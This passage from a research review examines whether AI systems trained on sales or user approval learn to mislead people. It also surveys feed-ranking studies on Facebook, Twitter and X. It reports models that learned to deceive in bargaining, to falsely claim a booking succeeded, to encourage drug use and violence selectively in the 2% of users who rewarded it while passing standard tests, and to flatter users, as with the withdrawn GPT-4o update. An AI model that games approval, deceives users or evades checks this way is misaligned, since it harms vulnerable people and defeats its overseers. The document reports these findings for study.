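The study therefore establishes only the third of the four links between a sale and a changed policy, that training can detect a gain and connect it to the text that produced it. It did not measure the effect on beliefs, and it does not show that changed beliefs produced the gain or that this gain is why the models changed. It would help to train the same models with an audience that could check each pitch against the product description. If the false claims disappeared, that would suggest they had survived because the first audience believed them. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented information because they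 can draw on outside knowledge.

### Bargaining for profit

In a later study, *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of language models bargain over cheap groceries, which gave the seller a direct financial reason to mislead. Each buyer had a maximum price and each seller a minimum, and in some rounds only one side knew both figures. In one exchange, a seller whose minimum was $1.29 offered the goods at $1.95 and called that a fair price.

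The researchers first tested five models they had not trained for bargaining, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2, also one of the five, scored the better-informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 1 meant misleading but technically true and 2 meant withholding information without lying. Average scores ranged from 1.0 to 1.3. The other side was slightly too trusting on a similar scale, yet its share of the available gains was 17 to 41 percentage points larger than the informed side's.

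Deception does not always help the side that uses it. The models misled each other and their counterparts tended to trust them, but the misleading side still did worse. The informed side tended to make concessions in response to the other side's ambitious first offer.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train models on profit alone. In several versions of the training, the models got better deals and became less honest, just as sales and misrepresentation rose together for Llama. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, prices moved in the seller's favour and the total gains from trade fell. The trained models may also have become better at haggling, which could explain the higher profits even if lying didn't contribute.

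### Training on approval

Many chatbots ask users to rate replies with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. These ratings cost the company nothing, and satisfied users may use the product more, so the company has a commercial reason to train on them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

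The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to behave safely. The same model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10, except in the setting about risky actions, where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-down. Each round of training made the model more likely to give replies like those in the top group and less likely to give replies like those in the bottom group. The new model then held another set of conversations.

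| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful habit or wish | Encourage it, including drug use and violence |
| Booking assistant whose booking tool always fails | News of a successful booking; errors drew low ratings | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | Later replies, if the user took the action and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks, so that more users took it |
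| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse the user's opinion, however extreme |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a tool that never works and risky actions that turn out well for the user.

The four settings differ in whether changing a user's belief is a means to approval. When the booking assistant falsely claims success, it earns a high rating only if the user believes the claim, so the false belief is a means. In the political setting, the user already holds the opinion and enjoys hearing it confirmed. She might become more certain, but the model earns its rating either way, so any change in her belief is a by-product. Most flattery works in the same way. Greater certainty could become a means over a longer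 horizon, if people who grow more certain of their views also return more often.

Williams and colleagues describe their finding as gaming of feedback rather than a deeper or more lasting change in users. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps, but the training was unstable, so this is weak evidence about longer conversations.

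### The vulnerable two per cent

Most people in a therapy-style conversation would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to gamble, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users vulnerable. These users, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The other users rewarded sound advice.

Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while still giving other users appropriate advice. In one demonstration, the trained model gave opposite kinds of advice to two users whose profiles differed mainly in a few character traits. The model also learned to use other differences between the profiles, so the result did not depend on the word "gullible".

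This selectivity is good evidence for the fourth link, that a policy changed because of a gain. The harmful replies went to the users who rewarded them, whereas a model that had simply become worse at giving advice would have given worse advice to everyone. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender gave similar evidence when it left out its polarising stage for centrists. The language model's gain, though, came from users' approval, which in this setting they could give without changing their minds.

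Selective behaviour is also hard to find. If a shop's sales assistant frightened only 2% of its customers about their water, a reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of missing the behaviour entirely. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same on standard tests of flattery and toxic language as it had before training, so those tests didn't reveal the behaviour either.

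Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first mixed conventional safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly. But the model's scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

In the second remedy, GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all. In one reply, it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed replies like this, which contain no false statement.

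The experiments did not include real users. The researchers instead point to a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people who judge their answers to factual and coding questions. The model earns approval when the judge believes its answer is correct. This study comes closer to the first two links than the simulations do, although it did not cover shopping or political opinions.

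### When the model cannot tell users apart

The model had profiles of the simulated therapy users that indicated which ones might reward harmful encouragement. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users' wishes are hidden from the model. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of such users from 0% to 50% and kept the rest of the training the same.

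The researchers tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Readers had judged half of the writers to be in the wrong. Before training, the model told 34% of that half that they had done nothing wrong. That figure rose by three to four percentage points for every ten points added to the share of training users who sought validation. With no such users, it stayed between 34% and 36%.

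The model became more willing to reassure everyone, though it could still tell who was at fault and who was not. Asking it to be honest made little difference. Reassurance of people at fault rose by 11 points among those who asked for honesty and by 13 points among those who made no request.

When the model could see each user's goal during training, it behaved much more like the one in the therapy setting. It reassured at least 96% of people who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. So whether training on approval leads to targeting or to general leniency depends partly on what the model can learn about its users. A chatbot that remembers past conversations has more information about them than one that sees only a single message.

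This study is a stronger test of the fourth link than the sales study because it includes a comparison population with no validation-seekers. Without those users, reassurance earned nothing extra and the same training produced little change, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the effect. The exception was one run with a second base model, in which reassurance still rose by six points. As in the earlier studies, nobody measured whether reassurance changed what people thought about their own conduct.

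People can approve of a reply that does not agree with them. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, asked real people to compare replies that made the same points in more or less receptive ways. Participants preferred the more receptive replies and were more willing to seek advice from whoever had written them. A company could therefore raise a chatbot's ratings by improving its manner without changing its advice. This resembles the better photograph in the shop example and has the same limit, because a chatbot can be courteous and still agree too quickly.

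### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Something similar happened in April 2025 with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI released an update to its underlying model, GPT-4o, on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

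The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited excessive agreement. Users can favour agreeable replies, so their ratings probably strengthened the shift. The company calls this an early assessment and says other possible causes include changes to memory and the use of fresher data. It did not publish an experiment separating their effects.

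After training the update, OpenAI tried it on a small group of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used the product. The results were favourable. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for excessive agreement and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. Within days, it decided that the launch had been a mistake.

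Users' ratings may be a poor defence against flattery. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of replies in which one reply used a manipulative tactic. Participants easily recognised some tactics, such as false claims of authority, but often missed flattery or took it for ordinary politeness. A few preferred the manipulative replies because they found them comforting or convenient.

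In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI reported that user approval had influenced both the training and the decision to launch. This is evidence for the third link in a real product and, if the early assessment is right, for part of the fourth. It does not show that the update changed anyone's beliefs, or that ratings rose because beliefs had changed, since a user can enjoy a flattering reply without believing it. Approval is also different from revenue, and OpenAI's account contains no sales figures.

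The case also does not show that training on approval is the main source of flattery in language models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed several openly published models through every saved stage of their training. It concludes that excessive agreement arises mainly in two earlier stages, when a model learns to predict ordinary text and then to imitate sample answers. This is compatible with the results from Reddit posts, where the model reassured a third of the people at fault before any training on reactions. A flattering chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its developer rewarded flattery.

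In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if people come to regret bad advice or tire of constant praise. But it would also reward the model for anything else that keeps ratings high over many conversations, including a user's growing belief that the chatbot is usually right.

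## What deployed systems maximise and what they promote

OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update after a small trial in which users' ratings looked good, and began withdrawing it within days. The kinds of influence a company can accidentally reward depend on what it measures and how long it waits before judging the results. Large platforms have published some of what they measure, but few of the details are recent. Outside researchers have also compared ranked feeds with what users would otherwise have seen.

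### Facebook's notifications

Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe a long-horizon system in commercial use at Facebook, where it chose which notifications to send to people's phones. The system it replaced scored each notification by combining predictions of how likely the person was to click on it and how likely it was to lead to a "meaningful interaction". According to Gauci and colleagues, this score missed any value that appeared long after the decision or that nobody could trace to a single notification.

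The new system used a form of Q-learning. For each possible notification it estimated two totals, Q(send) and Q(drop), each the reward it expected from then on if it made that choice. It sent the notification if

σ(Q(send) − Q(drop)) ≥ threshold

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The system earned reward for a person's interactions and activity on Facebook and paid a penalty for each notification it sent. An automatic control adjusted the threshold to keep the proportion of notifications sent close to the old system's. Facebook saw a significant rise in activity and meaningful interactions, which therefore probably did not come from sending more notifications.

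This system had the long horizon that the earlier argument requires, but it is less clear whether it had any information about people's opinions. Its inputs were "a set of features about the person and the notification candidate", and a similar system for people who manage Facebook pages used hundreds of features, but Gauci and colleagues do not list them. A record of which pages someone reads would reveal a good deal about their politics, even if no feature was labelled as political.

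Gauci and colleagues also describe a tool that checks, before training, whether at least one recorded feature both changes with the system's actions and helps to predict reward. This is a looser version of the path criterion, since a feature can predict reward without causing it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the engineering reason for such checks, which is that reinforcement learning adds nothing to an ordinary predictive score if nothing in the recorded state helps to predict the next state. A long-horizon system is therefore useful to a company in much the same circumstances in which it could gain by changing its users. However, the feature that passes the check could be something other than an opinion, such as the number of days since the person last opened the app.

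The system's results improved as it retrained each day on responses to its own decisions. Gauci and colleagues explain that a system that learns only from another system's decisions badly misjudges choices it has rarely seen, and new data correct those errors. Gradual changes in users might also produce this improvement, but that is a less ordinary explanation. They say the gains among page managers came from training over several weeks of data, which let the system identify people who intended to stay active if notified. This is close to Freitas-Groff's point that finding responsive people is easier than creating them, though Gauci and colleagues report no test that separates finding from creating. The system also had little scope to persuade anyone, because it could only send or drop a notification.

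In 2019, YouTube engineers published descriptions of recommenders based on reinforcement learning, but public information has not kept up with the systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still treats the description of Facebook's 2018 system as the clearest public account of what it takes to run reinforcement learning in a live product.

### What a feed's score counts

Most large feeds seem to work differently from the notification system. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants from universities, a research institute and seven large platforms. It describes the core of a typical ranking algorithm as a weighted sum of predictions about how a user will respond to an item. Hundreds of further terms may adjust this sum.

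In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of response, including reposting a tweet, replying to it, watching its video and lingering on it for at least two minutes. According to press reports in December 2021, TikTok's algorithm predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and viewing time. These are all predictions about how a user will respond to the item on offer, so a score built from them covers only the short term.

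Platforms also use signals other than engagement. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used models that predict how users would answer survey questions about an item, such as whether it was worth their time. Most also give substantial weight to measures of quality. For example, YouTube predicts whether a video is sensationalist, and Facebook has used ratings by paid reviewers and labels from fact-checkers.

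To say that a platform "maximises engagement" can therefore mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company may pursue a metric.

| Level | What the company decides with it | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | Which items to show one user now | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |
| Launch test, usually 1–2 weeks | Whether to release a new feature | Changes in clicks, items seen and quality |
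| Holdback, usually 6–12 months | How well a team has done, compared with users who did not get its new features | Changes in items seen, daily users and quality |
| Company or team goal | What the whole organisation works towards | Daily users, revenue, quality |

The higher levels have a much longer horizon than the score and are closer to revenue. Ranking by engagement does well on them. Several platforms keep some users on a mainly chronological feed, and those users spend substantially less time on the site and return less often, even after months or years. When Facebook and Instagram ran such experiments in 2020, average time spent over three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

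### Product tests as an outer loop

People choose the weights in the score partly by their results over weeks or months, so the process as a whole optimises over a longer period than the score covers. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, note that platforms run randomised tests to find the ranking that best keeps users coming back. In Krueger and colleagues' simulations, a similar outer loop made short-horizon learners behave in some ways like long-horizon ones.

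Suppose that one set of weights favours posts that convince people a crisis is coming, and that people who believe this check the site more often. A six-month holdback would show that the weights increased visits, and the company might keep them without learning why they worked. Cunningham and colleagues document such tests, but neither they nor Milli and colleagues report a case where the tests selected for changed beliefs, so this effect is an inference.

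Launch tests are long enough to detect some effects of this kind. The alarming article about tap water needed three visits to overtake the product listing, and a person who opens a feed every day makes fourteen visits in two weeks. In a shop whose customers come once a month, the same effect would take about two months to appear, so the article would fail a two-week test.

The search is also slow and coarse. Krueger and colleagues' outer loop compared 20 recommenders every ten steps, but a team that relies on six-month holdbacks gets two comparisons a year. Each comparison covers everything the team released in that time, so it cannot show which change brought people back. Cunningham and colleagues add that finding the weights that maximise long-term retention would take many large, long experiments, and that companies can try only a small part of the range of possible weights. Selecting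 for retention also discourages a strategy that worked in the simulations, driving away unpredictable users, because this can improve a recommender's prediction accuracy but reduces its daily users.

In two cases, the effect of a ranking change on how much people used a platform reversed over time. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer measures of quality, which mostly meant less protection against clickbait and pages crammed with adverts. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and saw about 0.4% more items. After two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

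Like the sales figures for the alarming article, these results show a loss at first and a gain later, but here the later gain came from an improvement in quality. They are good evidence that an outer loop can detect delayed effects on a real platform. Users' beliefs may even have changed, if they gradually learned whether the site was worth opening, but neither company's result distinguishes this from boredom or a change of habit. Longer tests could also lead a company to keep a feed that made people anxious, if anxious people returned.

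Companies can easily count every user's return visits, but surveys of attitudes detect little change. An internal Facebook document described measures of users' sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Product testing could therefore miss a harmful change in what users believe. But if ranking changes barely affect attitudes, as the surveys suggest, any extra visits caused by those shifts in attitude will usually be hard to detect too.

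### What Twitter's ranking promoted

Researchers outside the companies can't see most of these tests, but they can compare a ranked feed with a chronological one. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet.

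The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is medium.

| What participants reported | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's opponents or own side | +0.24 |
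| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling towards their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

As Milli and colleagues had predicted, ranking brought more anger and partisanship than a chronological feed of the same accounts. Readers also felt more of every emotion the study measured, although the researchers had expected ranking to leave them happier and less angry because companies test for retention. GPT-4's answers to the questions about the tweets' content gave broadly similar results to the participants' answers. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the study excluded adverts.

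Readers valued the ranked feed slightly more overall but valued its political tweets less. This is a fairly direct sign that the proxy differs from what people want, as when someone replies to a tweet they would rather not have seen.

The study gives much weaker evidence about whether people changed their minds. Participants rated how each tweet made them feel about the other side, from much worse to much better. Tweets from the two feeds were mixed together, so nobody read only one kind and then reported their opinions. Dislike of opponents is also an attitude rather than a belief about the world. The study recorded what people saw and how they reacted at the time, but not what they believed a week later.

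It also doesn't suggest that Twitter's algorithm needed to change anyone's opinions. A system that predicts replies will promote an infuriating tweet because it will draw replies today. It would promote the same tweet if every reader's opinions were fixed, so by the test used earlier, any lasting hostility would be a by-product. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports an experiment in which a browser extension removed hostile political posts from people's feeds on X, as Twitter is now called. Participants spent slightly less time on the site and gave fewer likes. Hostile posts therefore seem to increase engagement, but they can do so just by attracting attention.

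### X's feed and its users' values

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked whether X promotes posts that fit its users' values. They studied 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants described their own values using a standard list of 19, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values that posts expressed.

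The researchers looked at everything that participants' chosen accounts had posted and worked out which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked "For You" feed. They compared the order of each participant's values with the order of the values in the posts, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones.

| Compared with a person's own values | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
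|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts the person follows | 0.30 | Almost no difference between parties | Almost no difference between parties |
| Values that ranking amplifies | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the person liked | Not given | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the person reposted | Not given | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person replied to | Not given | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking tended to favour posts that didn't match those values, though the average mismatch was weak. In a second study, the mismatch remained for Democrats (−0.20), but the figure for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04). Participants thought the feed matched their values slightly.

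Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain much of this. People often reply to a post because they object to it, and code that the company published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. In an invented example, a user has a 20% chance of liking one post and no chance of replying to it. The user has only a 2% chance of liking another post, but a 1% chance of replying to it. Counting only likes and replies, the first post scores 0.20 and the second scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.29, so the feed ranks the second higher. If the user does reply, the algorithm predicts more replies and shows more such posts. This loop can run without changing the user's opinions, because the change is in the company's prediction.

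The evidence for that mechanism is thin. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement. If that share holds for the 961 labelled responses, which came from 149 people, the figures for replies are based on about 65 responses. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. Their data are from 2024, so the figures may not describe the present feed.

Some accounts of the study go further than its data, which measure values, not anger. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says that people engage more with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable. The table shows the opposite for likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies. Only Democrats' replies went, on average, to posts that conflicted with their values, and the conflict was slight.

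In an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, ranking raised the share of right-leaning posts by 2.9 percentage points overall and by 2.5 points among political posts, according to a summary by QUT, an Australian university. Nature Asia reports that the ranked feed also showed more posts by activists and demoted traditional news outlets. These are also measures of exposure, and the experiment separately tested the effect of that exposure on opinions.

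### Whether ranking follows demand

A feed may be full of partisan anger because its users like it. On this view, ranking reflects a taste that people already have, and critics are wrong to see the company's customers as victims. Studies that find a link between anger and engagement can't rule this out, because people who enjoy angry posts also choose to follow angry accounts.

YouTube is the best-known case. Many commentators thought its recommendations led people step by step towards extreme videos. Milli and colleagues cite later research, including work by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, which found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other sites. Those viewers had shown some interest of their own. Some auditors use automated accounts to record what YouTube recommends for a given viewing history. This method can test whether recommendations become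 more extreme, but not whether they change people's opinions.

Comparisons with chronological feeds also give the demand explanation some support. In the 2020 experiments, switching people to a chronological feed raised the share of items from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Twitter's chronological group saw about 8% more tweets that the company classed as marginally abusive. If ranking were the main source of bad material, removing it should have reduced that material. But Cunningham and colleagues note that the ranked feeds in these comparisons also used quality measures. The comparisons therefore tested whole products and do not show the effect of ranking by engagement alone.

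Milli and colleagues tested the demand explanation by asking people which tweets they wanted to see. They made a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted, out of the 20 or so that person had read. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own, so what people say they want does not fully explain what the algorithm showed them.

Attacks on the reader's political opponents were about as common in the third feed as in Twitter's ranking, though. The third feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Its effect on how readers felt about the two sides did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's ranking. People therefore seem to want some of the hostility, at least when they must choose from 20 tweets, half of which an engagement algorithm has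 already picked.

Demand is also partly a result of earlier ranking. People follow accounts that they first saw in their feed, so even a chronological feed includes accounts that the algorithm once promoted. Likewise, someone may have subscribed to an extreme channel after the system recommended it. This makes it hard to tell how much of a person's taste existed beforehand, and neither audit followed people for long enough to find out.

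If the demand explanation is right and these systems promote what people already want, that counts heavily against the claim that they change beliefs because doing so is profitable. A system that can get clicks by catering to existing tastes doesn't need to create new ones. The explanation does less to address the concern that beliefs change as a by-product, since a person who chooses to read ten attacks on the other side may still end up believing that the other side is worse than it is.

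### What ranking teaches publishers

In all the audits described so far, researchers took the existing posts as given and examined which ones the algorithm selected. But people write posts with an audience in mind, and they can see which ones spread. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking acts as a selection environment for messages. People who post learn which messages it rewards, so the supply gradually changes for everyone.

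Suppose outside sellers write the listings in the tap-water shop, and its recommender ranks them by predicted sales. A seller who adds a warning about lead moves up the page, and others notice and copy the warning. The recommender only predicts sales, while the sellers look for wording that frightens people. After a few months, customers who sort the listings by date instead of using the recommender's ranking will see the warning as often as anyone else.

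This gives a short-horizon system access to a much wider search than its own training provides. Thousands of publishers can each try several posts a day and keep what works, much as El and Zou's training kept whichever sales pitch the simulated audience preferred. Albanie and colleagues' example of fake political stories in the 2016 American election fits this pattern. If convinced readers share a story more than sceptical ones do, making readers believe it can become a way to get more shares, even if the platform's system wasn't trained to change beliefs.

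Facebook's records contain a similar case. In 2019 the company found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly copied posts that had already drawn high engagement. They didn't need a view about American religion or race, because they could use engagement figures to decide what to post.

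A publisher would learn from such figures that people share posts about the opposing political side more than posts about their own. An analysis of Facebook and Twitter posts, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that they did so about twice as often. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that as content approaches the limit of what the rules allow, "people will engage with it more on average", even when they say afterwards that they dislike it.

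In the same year, Facebook changed the aim of its feed to "meaningful social interactions", a score intended to favour exchanges between people. Its own tests suggested that the change had little effect on users. The number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months.

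Leaked internal research shows that Facebook analysts found in 2019 that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale. In 2020, they found that posts with the widest reach were more likely than average to be ones that users called "bad for the world". In 2021, Facebook stopped giving any weight to predicted comments and shares for political posts.

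The reassuring tests and the discouraging research are compatible. If publishers respond to a new ranking by writing angrier posts, those posts also reach the users in the experiment who kept the old ranking. Both groups are then worse off, and comparing them shows no difference. Cunningham and colleagues say that many publishers report being sensitive to ranking in ways that experiments on individual users miss. Milli and colleagues' audit may likewise understate the effect of Twitter's algorithm, because years of ranking had already influenced the posts that appeared in the chronological feed.

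It is harder to establish how much publishers changed what they wrote. The leaked analyses show that poor posts did well, which could have happened even if nobody had written differently. Social Media Today's *Harvard study documents the rise in divisive posts on X* summarises an analysis of about three million posts from 2013 to 2025. Among citizens' posts about policy, the share expressing anger rose from 20% to 50%, and angry posts drew substantially more reposts. This is what one would expect if Clementson is right. But the sharp rise began after the American presidential election of 2016, and Twitter introduced its ranked feed the same year, so the timing fits a change in politics as well as a change in the algorithm.

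## Randomised experiments on social media feeds

A randomised experiment can separate the effects of a ranked feed from those of political events or a change in the audience. Researchers assign people to different feeds by chance, so the groups are alike on average at the start and live through the same events. If their opinions later differ by more than chance would usually produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the feed, unless different kinds of people dropped out of each group.

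Most of these experiments measure political attitudes rather than factual beliefs. A common measure is affective polarisation, which is dislike of the opposing political side. Participants rate their feelings towards each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers usually report an effect with a 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fits the data reasonably well.

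### Switching ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. For three months, they randomly moved some consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one, which showed the newest posts first, while the others kept the ranked feed.

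In the 2020 experiments mentioned earlier, people on the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts, more posts from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil language. The researchers still detected no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

Other experiments with Meta gave similar results. Researchers cut the number of reshared posts, showed people less from sources that shared their politics, or removed political adverts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of all these changes on political attitudes as robustly null.

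A null result for a whole feed can hide effects that cancel out. Seeing more untrustworthy political posts might push attitudes one way while seeing fewer insults pushes them the other, and the experiment would measure only the net effect. Participants had also used the ranked feed before the study began, so the experiment tested whether three months without it would undo its influence, not whether ranking had influenced them in the first place.

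The ranked feed in this comparison may also have contained less misinformation than usual. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, to which Guess and colleagues replied, Bagchi and colleagues objected that Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking during the study in ways that reduced misinformation. The comparison is still fair, because users were randomly assigned to a feed and both groups used the platform over the same weeks, but it shows less about ranking in ordinary times. If the temporary measures removed a good deal of untrustworthy material from the ranked feed, they would partly explain why the chronological feed contained more of it. An ordinary ranked feed might also have influenced people more, and switching it off might then have made a difference.

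Any experiment on a live platform has this weakness. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) cite the letter when they warn that a company can alter its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing, a risk that their own experiment also ran.

### Switching ranking on at X

In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, which allowed Gauthier and colleagues to run an experiment without the company's help. In July they recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed they already used, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed until a second survey about seven weeks later, which 4,965 people completed.

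These people had started on different feeds, so the study contains two experiments. It tests the effect of switching ranking off among the 3,759 people who started on the ranked feed, and the effect of switching it on among the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed.

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
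| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Turning on feed ranking raised the priority people gave to Republican issues, such as immigration, inflation and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7, so the true effect could be slight or quite large. The effect was 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) on views of the Trump investigations and 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0) on views of Zelensky.

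With so many questions, a few could show an effect by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. The index shifted in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). Their combined measure of party identity and affective polarisation barely changed.

These outcomes mix preferences with beliefs. A voter's ranking of issues is a preference. The questions about Trump come closer to measuring beliefs, since one was whether the investigations were an attempt to stop his campaign.

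Switching ranking off had no comparable effect. The index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, and the published *p*-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A reversal of 0.12 lies well outside that range, so this is a fairly precise null result.

Switching ranking on seems to have mainly affected the views of Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample is too small for a reliable comparison between parties. About 22% of participants dropped out before the second survey. The rate was almost identical for the two assigned feeds, and Gauthier and colleagues found that dropout could not explain the results. About 85% of those who finished said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

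### Followed accounts that persist

Gauthier and colleagues think the two experiments' results differ because people keep following accounts they find through the ranked feed. X's ranked feed includes posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow. A user who likes a post may follow its author, and will then still see that author's posts after switching to the chronological feed.

The researchers checked this with data on the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32). They did not become significantly more or less likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. People who switched ranking off followed much the same kinds of accounts as people who kept it on.

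The researchers then looked at what participants would see with ranking turned off. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to seven weeks of ranking had chronological feeds with 9.0 percentage points (2.6 to 15.5), or 60%, more posts from conservative accounts than those who never switched. The researchers found no such difference before the experiment, so it probably came from accounts that people followed during it.

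After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed gave survey answers close to those of people who had used it all along, as one would expect if ranking changes people within weeks and the change then lasts. However, the two groups had originally chosen different feeds, and people who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had degrees and used X more for news. Reweighting the sample to remove such differences did not alter the results, but it could not remove unmeasured differences, such as a wish to control what one reads, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to it.

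The weakest step in the explanation is the last one, that following activists changed people's opinions. The experiment randomised who got the ranked feed, but not who followed an activist. Some people may have become more conservative from reading posts in the ranked feed, and then followed the activists as a result.

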